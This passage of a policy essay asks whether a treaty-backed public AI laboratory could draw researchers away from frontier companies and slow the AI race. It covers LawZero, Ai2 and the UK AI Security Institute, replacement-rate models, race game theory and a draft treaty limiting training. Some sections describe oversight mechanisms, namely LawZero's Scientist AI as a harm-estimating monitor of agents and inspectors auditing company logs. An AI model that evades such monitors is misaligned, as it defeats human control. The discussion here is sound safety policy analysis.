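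Discovery Loop is closer to the centre of the race. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three colleagues, and it soon raised $1.2 billion. Its AI agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and use the results to plan more experiments, beginning with research on machine learning itself. The thousand company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter were worried about this kind of work. Inc. Russia lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the investors, so Google still has a stake in its former scientists' work. Another investor is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

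The start-ups have also had trouble keeping people. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025. In January 2026 two of its co-founders and another early member went back to OpenAI, and a third co-founder had already left for Meta. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise", but who also mentioned some earlier frustration about the company's unclear product plans. In France, three of the five founders of H Company left, apparently because investors had too much control over its direction (Verdict).

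Kahn and Goldman also point out that the largest companies buy so many chips that they are Nvidia's priority customers, so a young laboratory with plenty of money may still have to wait for them. A treaty laboratory would have the same problem. It would also have no shares to offer. Thinking Machines did, and those founders still left less than a year after its record funding round.

### LawZero

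LawZero is probably the closest existing organisation to the proposed public laboratory. It is a non-profit in Montreal that does safety research, and two governments have agreed to fund it. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, launched it in June 2025 with more than a dozen researchers. It began with US$30 million from donors and later won a large grant from the Gates Foundation, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

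Bengio's team is developing what it calls Scientist AI. Companies increasingly build AI agents that pursue goals and act by themselves, but Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only explain the world and answer questions about it. Developers could use it to check an agent's actions. Before the agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical framework for arguing that such a system is safe. The argument will apply to a real system trained at a large scale only if that system meets the framework's assumptions.

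LawZero received public funding quickly. In February 2026 Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named its work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Seven months later they committed up to C$300 million. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million. The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and LawZero's own computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026). The total is about €185 million, less than a quarter of what the cheapest laboratory in the earlier estimate would cost over three years.

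LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from both market and government pressure. The ministers who announced the funding emphasized national interests. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen "sovereign AI capacity", and his German counterpart made a similar point about technological sovereignty. The organization has an independent board, but no treaty obliges either government to keep paying if LawZero's research helps a rival country or upsets an important company.

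It is also unclear how many of LawZero's researchers have left the race. Many of them have connections to Mila, the academic AI institute in Quebec where LawZero started, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. There seems to be no public count of its staff at the end of 2026, or of how many came from frontier companies. LawZero does offer an alternative to people who might otherwise have joined a company, but it is too new for anyone to know whether they will stay.

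### The Allen Institute for AI

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has a longer and less encouraging history. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the non-profit in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in early 2026. It is best known for OLMo, a family of language models that it publishes openly.

Ali Farhadi led machine-learning work at Apple before he took charge of Ai2 in July 2023. He resigned in March 2026. Ai2's board chairman, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on compute. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of donations.

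Farhadi then joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports that three colleagues went with him, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* later put the number at ten or more, including the core of the OLMo team.

Ai2's funding was changing at the time. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on Allen's instructions. People who knew about the plans told GeekWire that the fund would stop giving Ai2 a general sum each year and ask for individual proposals instead. They expected it to favor practical uses of AI over building open models, which is expensive. A spokesperson for the fund said Ai2's mission had not changed and the fund was still developing its strategy.

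The researchers left Ai2 even though all its programmes for 2026 were fully funded. Hajishirzi left while helping to lead a five-year project to build open models for science, which had $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. Regular contributions from member states would have protected the institute from one foundation changing its mind, but they would not have satisfied Farhadi unless they also paid for compute on the scale of Microsoft's. A public laboratory that cannot afford to build the largest models should also expect to lose researchers who love building them.

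### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It soon hired people from frontier AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki say they want Europe to copy this approach because well-known scientists attract others.

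The institute's pay is good for the civil service but low for the industry. In 2025 it advertised research and engineering jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top of that range is close to the lowest pay level in the earlier budget for a public laboratory, and far below what the institute's senior staff could earn at their old companies. The institute still had more than 100 technical staff that year, on a budget of about £66 million.

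Several frontier companies let it test their models before release, which few start-ups can do, so a specialist in dangerous capabilities can leave a company and still study the newest systems. Its staff can also influence the companies, which may fix problems the staff find. These advantages might appeal to a safety researcher who stays at a company because someone less careful would take over the job. The companies give access to their models voluntarily, though, and could reduce it.

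The institute is the clearest example of an employer that offers researchers a way out of the AI race, because they can move from training models to testing them for the government. It is harder to say how long they stay, since the institute does not appear to publish its staff turnover or how many former employees have gone to frontier companies. Those companies would find them useful because they know how governments test models. The institute is also a national body, so it could hardly reassure a researcher from China who did not want to work for a Western government.

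### Universities

Universities, the oldest alternative to company research, have long been losing AI researchers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States for two decades. By 2019, 68% of them worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia. Researchers who moved to industry for good published 65% fewer papers a year afterwards, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia.

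Young researchers account for most of the increase in moves. Among computer scientists with doctorates, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020.

Companies tend to recruit people soon after a visible success. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared authors who got a paper into a leading AI conference with similar authors whose papers it rejected. An acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to a top company by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. They estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers a year because of these moves. Some of those papers would have helped the companies too, so it is unclear whether losing them slows the race.

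A few academics have explained why they stay in academia. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar (2026) worry that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies, whose staff use models months ahead of the public ones. If professors and students keep leaving for these companies, too few independent experts may remain to help govern what the companies build.

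The argument is good, but Frazier and Chandar were in an unusually easy position to act on it. Frazier studies law and Chandar studies AI's effects on the economy, so neither has to train large models to do important work. A machine-learning professor who stays at a university may have to give up some research questions. Even safety research increasingly takes place at companies and at non-profits with more resources than universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes.

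Researchers who take a university post do not always leave the AI race. A growing share of academic AI researchers' income comes from second jobs. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna all expected to remain professors at the University of Washington while working on superintelligence at Microsoft. A public laboratory would need a clear rule about outside work, or some of its staff could still take part in the race through second jobs.

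### Comparing the destinations

The table gives the year in which each organisation started.

| Destination | Funding | Compute | Outcome after two years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | About $130 million in donations, then investors | Microsoft's data centres from 2019 | Saw by 2017 that it needed billions a year; became a frontier company |
| Anthropic (2021) | $704 million in its first two years | Mostly Google and Amazon | Released Claude in 2023; became a frontier company |
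| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | About $8 billion | Google chips, then Nvidia's; tenfold growth planned | No product; one of three founders now at Meta |
| 29 research start-ups (over two years) | $23 billion in total | Varies; many compete for chips | Too early for most; some founders have returned to large companies |
| LawZero (2025) | Donors, then up to C$300 million from two governments | Its own centre planned in Canada | Too early |
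| Allen Institute for AI (2014) | Mainly Allen's estate and foundation | Too little for the largest models | Lost at least ten people to Microsoft in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute (2023) | About £66 million a year | Public supercomputers, and access to companies' models | Has hired senior company researchers; turnover not public |
| Universities | Grants and teaching income | Usually small | Long-term loss of AI researchers to industry |

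The organisations with the most compute are the ones most deeply in the race. However, the cases are not a fair sample, so they don't show that every laboratory with a lot of compute ends up there. OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they raised billions of dollars. A group that left Google in 2015 and refused investors' money might have closed quietly or still be doing modest research, and few people would have heard of it. The table therefore probably exaggerates how reliably new laboratories join the race.

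People also chose where to go. Farhadi wanted to build the largest models, so he would probably not have stayed long at the AI Security Institute. Irving was already working on safety before he joined the institute. If people stay longer at government institutes than at start-ups, it may be because patient people choose the institutes. A treaty laboratory that hired more ambitious people could lose them as quickly as Thinking Machines did.

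The people who matter most to the proposal are the hardest to find. Someone who leaves a frontier company to teach, retrain as a doctor or look after a child rarely makes the news, and may not update a public profile for years. Jacob Coxon became known because he announced his resignation publicly. Dozens of others could have left for similar reasons without saying so, or almost none.

A better study would follow everyone who left the frontier companies in a particular year, whatever they did next, and record what work they were doing two and five years later. The AI Security Institute could go further by using its own records to compare applicants from frontier companies who narrowly got a job offer with those who narrowly missed one, much as Miserocchi and her colleagues did with conference papers. If far more of the rejected applicants were still training frontier models five years later,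 that would be good evidence that a public employer can take people out of the race and keep them out.

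## How departures change the race

Suppose an international laboratory recruits 5% of the researchers at the frontier companies and keeps all of them. Those researchers have left the race, but their old employers will start filling the empty posts, and the remaining colleagues who argue for caution will have fewer allies.

### Replacement

How much a company slows down depends on how many researchers leave, how well it replaces them, and how much its progress depends on people rather than computing power. A rough formula puts these together:

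slowdown ≈ a × f × (1 − r × q)

Here f is the share of researchers who leave, r is the share of leavers the company replaces, and q is the quality of the replacements relative to the people they replace. The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to research labour. If a were 1, a company with half as many researchers would progress half as fast. If a is 0.4, it would still progress at about 76% of its old speed, because the remaining researchers would have more chips each and would duplicate less of one another's work.

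Suppose 5% leave and the company replaces 80% of them with people who are 90% as good. The replacements do 72% of the leavers' work, so the company loses 28% of 5%, or 1.4% of its research labour. If a is 0.4, progress slows by 0.56%, about two days a year. All four values are illustrative, and nobody seems to have published measurements of r or q for a frontier company. The table shows the results for other values.

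| Leave (f) | Replaced (r) | Quality (q) | a | Slowdown | Days lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 0.4 | 0.56% | 2 |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 0.4 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 5% | None | – | 0.4 | 2% | 7 |
| 5% | 80% | 90% | 0.75 | 1.1% | 4 |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.75 | 9% | 33 |

A laboratory of 500 researchers could cause roughly the departures in the 10% row if it hired only from the companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. The estimate is based on a count of 2,708 named contributors to models from six developers, and it allows for companies that publish no such lists. On Zeki Data's wider count, the same laboratory would set the companies back by only about one day a year. They would lose a month only if there were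 a mass departure and the replacements were poor.

The companies are also used to hiring quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total staff of frontier companies doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, a company that lost 5% of its staff would return to its earlier size in 17 to 27 days. It would have hired those people anyway, so if it replaced nobody who left, it would be less than a month behind its hiring plan.

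The delay might not keep growing, either. Cunningham and colleagues start from a standard economic model in which ideas become harder to find as a field advances. A company that has fallen slightly behind faces slightly easier problems, so its rate of progress recovers. As a rough calibration, they assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms both triple every year. With those figures, the departure in the table's first row causes a delay of about two days in total, not two days every year. To keep adding two days a year, the laboratory would have to recruit another 5% of researchers every year.

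### How much progress depends on researchers

No one seems to have published a direct estimate of *a* for a frontier company, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to infer it from research budgets. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Otherwise, the company could get more research for the same money by buying more of one input and less of another. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.

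That would make *a* about a third at most, because doubling researchers' effort less than doubles the rate of progress. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, an effect economists call "stepping on toes".

Other figures are higher. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use an exponent of three quarters for research labour in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but they take it from economists who studied research in many industries, so it is probably too high for companies that spend more on computing than on researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research with an exponent of 0.2 for computing power. If the exponents add up to 1, as in the textbook version of that equation, labour's would be 0.8. For much of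 that period, though, AI researchers had very little computing power by today's standards.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving researcher effort would have had one of the smallest effects, and halving the fall in computing costs the largest. Many answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

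Better statistics may not settle this soon, because labour and computing power grew together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that some gains attributed to better software may have depended on larger computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily companies can substitute labour and computing power for each other, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. If substitution is hard, the scarcer of the two matters more. At Google, where researchers were queuing for chips, that may have been computing power.

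With the replacement rates in the table's first row, any value of a between 0.25 and 0.8 gives a delay of one to four days a year, so the uncertainty changes the result by only a few days.

### People with rare knowledge

The formula treats every researcher as average, which is a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They quote David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who put the number of people he would trust "with a giant dollar amount of compute" at "sub-150". If a public laboratory hired 15 such people, it would have only 0.3% of the 5,000 researchers but perhaps a tenth of those who can lead a frontier project.

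In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), Axios reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. The reasoning about budget shares implies that someone who earns a hundred times as much as a colleague contributes about a hundred times as much. That probably overstates their contribution, since a company also pays to keep that person away from its rivals.

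How long the damage would last is uncertain. AI Frontiers argues that employees move constantly between roles and share breakthroughs on their company's internal chat, so a method is seldom known to only one person. Judgement about which expensive experiment to run next is harder to pass on. Losing several people who have it could plausibly delay a project by months, but nobody seems to have measured this. The departures of Noam Shazeer and John Jumper from Google may eventually provide some evidence, though both went to competitors.

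### Automated research

A company may also replace a researcher with software. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies regularly ask their staff how far AI tools could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Anthropic has already asked its staff a similar question about one of its models. If a model can do a departing researcher's work, r rises even if the company hires nobody.

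The evidence so far suggests that AI makes departing researchers easier to replace. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

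But automation can make some people more important before it makes them less so. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, some of which only humans can do. When AI speeds up the rest, the human tasks limit the pace of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes parts of the work that might remain bottlenecks, such as handling ambiguous goals and waiting to learn whether a new algorithm helped. For a few years, losing a junior engineer could matter less than it does now, and losing an experienced research leader could matter more. If AI eventually takes over the remaining tasks too, recruiting researchers away from a company will do almost nothing to slow it down.

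In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the usual computing power but fewer and slower researchers. If that company would make much less progress, then one with a huge number of fast automated researchers should make much more. Someone who expects departures to slow the race a lot should therefore also expect automation to speed it up a lot, which leaves less time for the departures to matter.

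### If the new laboratory competes

A small change in overall speed can matter less than a change in the gap between competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses this using a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's own "enmity". A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

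Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the trailing team has an enmity of 1, it will cut safety as far as it must to win. The leader can prevent that only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, so that the trailing team would have to abandon safety completely just to draw level. The chance of disaster is then 70%. If the trailing team's enmity is 0.5, it benefits somewhat if the leader wins safely, so it is less willing to risk disaster and the leader can keep its safety at 0.6. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the trailing team's enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

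Departures change the risk by changing the size of the lead. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%. If a public laboratory recruits from the leading team and cuts the lead to 0.25, the chance rises to 75%. If it recruits the same number of researchers from the trailing team and widens the lead to 0.35, the chance falls to 65%. This supports Brundage's view that a developer with a clear lead could take its time over safety, and it means that a laboratory should consider where its recruits come from.

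The race gets more dangerous if the new laboratory joins it. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two is a third when there are two teams and a quarter when there are three. With full enmity and full information, a third team therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. A laboratory like the one the *Blueprint* proposes would build frontier models, so it would be another team in the race. OpenAI also added a team when its founders set it up as a safer alternative to Google.

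A public laboratory could reduce this problem by having very low enmity. If its treaty required it to stop competing with a careful rival, that rival would have no reason to cut corners to beat it. But the rival would have to believe the promise, and a similar promise in OpenAI's charter did not stop its competitors from racing.

In the model, the danger also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, partly because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks. A laboratory that published precise rankings of the companies could therefore make the race more dangerous. However, teams in the model cannot make binding safety promises that others can check, which an inspection agreement would be meant to allow. The model's percentages also depend entirely on the assumed numbers and are not forecasts.

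### A game that players can refuse to join

More hopefully, the biologist Christoph Hauert and colleagues showed in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2002) that letting people opt out of a bad game may restore cooperation among those who play it.

Imagine five players who can each pay one unit into a pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among the five, including anyone who paid nothing. If everybody pays, each player makes a profit of 2 units. If one player keeps their unit while the others pay, that player makes 2.4 and the others make 1.4 each. Everyone is therefore tempted to keep their unit, but if they all do, nobody makes a profit.

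Hauert and colleagues add the choice of staying out for a small, safe payoff, say 0.5. Once most players are freeloading, staying out earns more, so people leave and the groups shrink. In a group of two, a player who contributes one unit gets 1.5 back from it, so contributing is worthwhile even for a selfish person. Cooperation recovers and people rejoin, but as the groups grow, freeloading returns. The population keeps cycling through contributing, freeloading and staying out. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) found similar cycles when students played such a game.

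In an AI race, contributing would mean developing AI carefully, freeloading would mean racing, and staying out would mean joining the public laboratory. But the game depends on players who stay out getting a payoff that is safe whatever the others do, and nobody can offer that to an AI researcher. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, but he would still die if AI killed everyone. The game therefore doesn't give us grounds to expect that enough departures would make the remaining companies careful.

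Researchers face this shared danger whether they leave or stay, so it does not in itself make leaving less attractive. But those mainly concerned about the danger will choose to work where they can reduce it most, which may well be inside a company.

The AI race also doesn't match the shrinking groups in Hauert's game. When researchers resign, the number of competing companies stays the same. Even if a whole country dropped out, the others could continue. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. In the Armstrong model, two players are enough for a dangerous race. Even in Hauert's game the benefits are modest, because over a full cycle the players do no better on average than those who stay out.

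### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), is the standard account of the choice between leaving and complaining. One of his examples was the Nigerian state railway, which stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch, so the railway lost its most determined critics. Public money covered the lost revenue, so its managers had little reason to improve the service.

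A public laboratory could do the same to a frontier company. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on safety, and 50 people leave, all from the safety team. At the replacement rates in the table's first row, the safety team would lose 14% of its labour and the rest of the company would lose none. The company would train models just as fast but know less about whether they were dangerous. The 50 would presumably continue their safety research at the laboratory, so the world might lose none of that research, but they could no longer object in company meetings before a model was released.

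Hirschman also described a trap for people whose organisation harms everyone, including those who leave it. Resigning does not protect them, so the worse its decisions become, the more they feel they have to stay to prevent even worse ones. He had in mind American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War but did not resign. Safety researchers who stay at frontier companies because they think someone less careful would replace them reason in much the same way. Some are probably right, but they cannot tell from this argument when they have stopped making a difference.

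But voice also depends on exit, because managers have more reason to listen to an employee who could easily go elsewhere. Hirschman (1993) later concluded that exit and voice had reinforced each other in the fall of East Germany, because the flight of so many citizens in 1989 encouraged those who stayed to protest. A public laboratory could therefore influence a company even if few of the company's staff moved there, as long as they could plausibly threaten to.

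### Staff pressure in 2026

Events at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this kind of leverage is real. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers.

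An unnamed OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. This is the most direct evidence that the risk of departures affects company policy, but it is one person's opinion. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the pace of the company's technical progress ultimately drives its positions. Executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents, so outsiders can't tell how much staff influenced company policy.

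Researchers at Anthropic made it harder for the company to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When Coxon resigned and criticised the company in public, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and kept their jobs. His exit gave them an occasion to speak, which largely fits the argument in Hirschman's later essay.

On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information and said they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi treats the firings as a signal about dissent, but the public facts do not show whether the three had anything in common with the company's critics.

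The leverage belongs mainly to a few people with very scarce skills, and so far they have used it mostly on political donations, state laws and government contracts. Curi gives no example of researchers making a company train its models more slowly, and even the letter about pacing the frontier did not demand that.

Much of this leverage probably comes from competition between the companies. A researcher who dislikes OpenAI's lobbying can threaten to join Anthropic, in which case OpenAI would lose the researcher's skills and a rival would gain them. Someone who objects to the whole race can't very convincingly threaten to join another company in it. A good job at a public laboratory would make that person's threat to leave believable, and conditional acceptances by a whole group would make the threat stronger.

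### Distance from the companies

Chatham House raises the related worry that safety researchers who moved to a CERN for AI would be further from the leading companies and less able to monitor risks there. The best safety research may need to happen next to the most advanced development, where researchers can see how the systems and the company work. Even when a company publishes its findings, outsiders learn about them late.

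This is a strong objection to a laboratory that recruits only safety researchers to Geneva. It applies much less to recruiting people who make training more efficient, since the public gains little from having them work on the next model. To slow the race without weakening safety, a laboratory would recruit more of these people, although they may be less worried and harder to persuade.

The laboratory could also send former company employees back into AI companies as inspectors. AI Frontiers describes inspectors who would work alongside a company's staff, question them, and have read-only access to its messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would see roughly what the company's own head of security sees. The laboratory could employ such inspectors and rotate them between companies and its own research teams. Former employees would know where to look, though a company might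 reasonably object to being inspected by its own former staff.

Inspectors could report a broken rule, but unlike employees, they could not talk a team out of a bad idea before anyone had written it down.

### What a limit would do to researchers' jobs

If departures alone barely slow the race, governments could limit AI development directly. That would also change how many researchers need somewhere to go.

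Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty to do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitors those above 10²². Companies have already completed runs larger than the ban would allow, including the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor any group of more than 16 top-end chips.

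Article VIII of the draft restricts research as well as training. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue. Scher and colleagues include these restrictions because better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working.

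Many of the people who now improve frontier models would lose their current work under such a treaty. Article IX would have governments keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish people who do banned research. It also allows for interviews with people who used to do such research and for monitoring of their employment status, but it doesn't oblige anyone to offer them a job.

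The commentary on the draft acknowledges that technical experts "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement", and suggests using incentives as well as penalties to keep them away from banned work. It cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid Soviet weapons scientists. It also cites the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after 1945 as an example of controlling researchers by paying them well.

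The Moscow centre is a better precedent for paying scientists than for monitoring them, since auditors could see little of their work outside its projects. A laboratory with full-time staff would make monitoring easier, because governments would know where its researchers were and what they worked on. The researchers might well prefer a job there to regular interviews with foreign officials.

### Which should come first

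A limit on development would solve several of the laboratory's recruiting problems. Shares in frontier companies would probably lose much of their value, so researchers would have less to give up by leaving. The collapse of Soviet salaries had a similar effect on weapons scientists. Companies could not legally hire replacements to do banned research. The laboratory would also stop falling further behind, because nobody else could train larger models.

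The laboratory's purpose would change too. Once the treaty limited the race, the laboratory would no longer need to recruit researchers to slow it. The danger would then be that a few unemployed experts joined a secret project or moved to a country outside the treaty, and a decent public job would give them less reason to do so. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large hidden effort, but that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could be much harder to find.

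Not all 5,000 researchers would need a place at the international body. AI Frontiers expects companies in a slowdown to move money from general capabilities to narrower systems for science and to problems such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. Companies could keep many of their researchers for that work. Others would take university posts or ordinary software jobs.

An AI treaty could come suddenly, after an accident or a political crisis, so a laboratory that waited for one could still start late, as the Moscow centre did. A small laboratory could start earlier by working on verification, which Scher and colleagues want the treaty's technical body to develop further. According to AI Frontiers, human inspectors could enforce a slowdown without new technology, so governments would not have to wait for the laboratory's results. But inspectors with full access would see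 many trade secrets, and better tools could make the arrangement easier for both countries to accept.

Such a laboratory would need only a few dozen people at first, and hiring them would do little to slow the companies. Governments could agree in advance to expand it when a limit took effect. They could also set aside money for salaries and list the research that displaced staff could legally do.

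Scher and colleagues expect a halt to continue until researchers can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades, so short grants like those for Soviet scientists would not be enough. Paying all 5,000 researchers €150,000 a year would cost €750 million annually, or €15 billion over twenty years before inflation. The Centre for Future Generations' full institution would cost about twice that in its first three years, mostly for computers.
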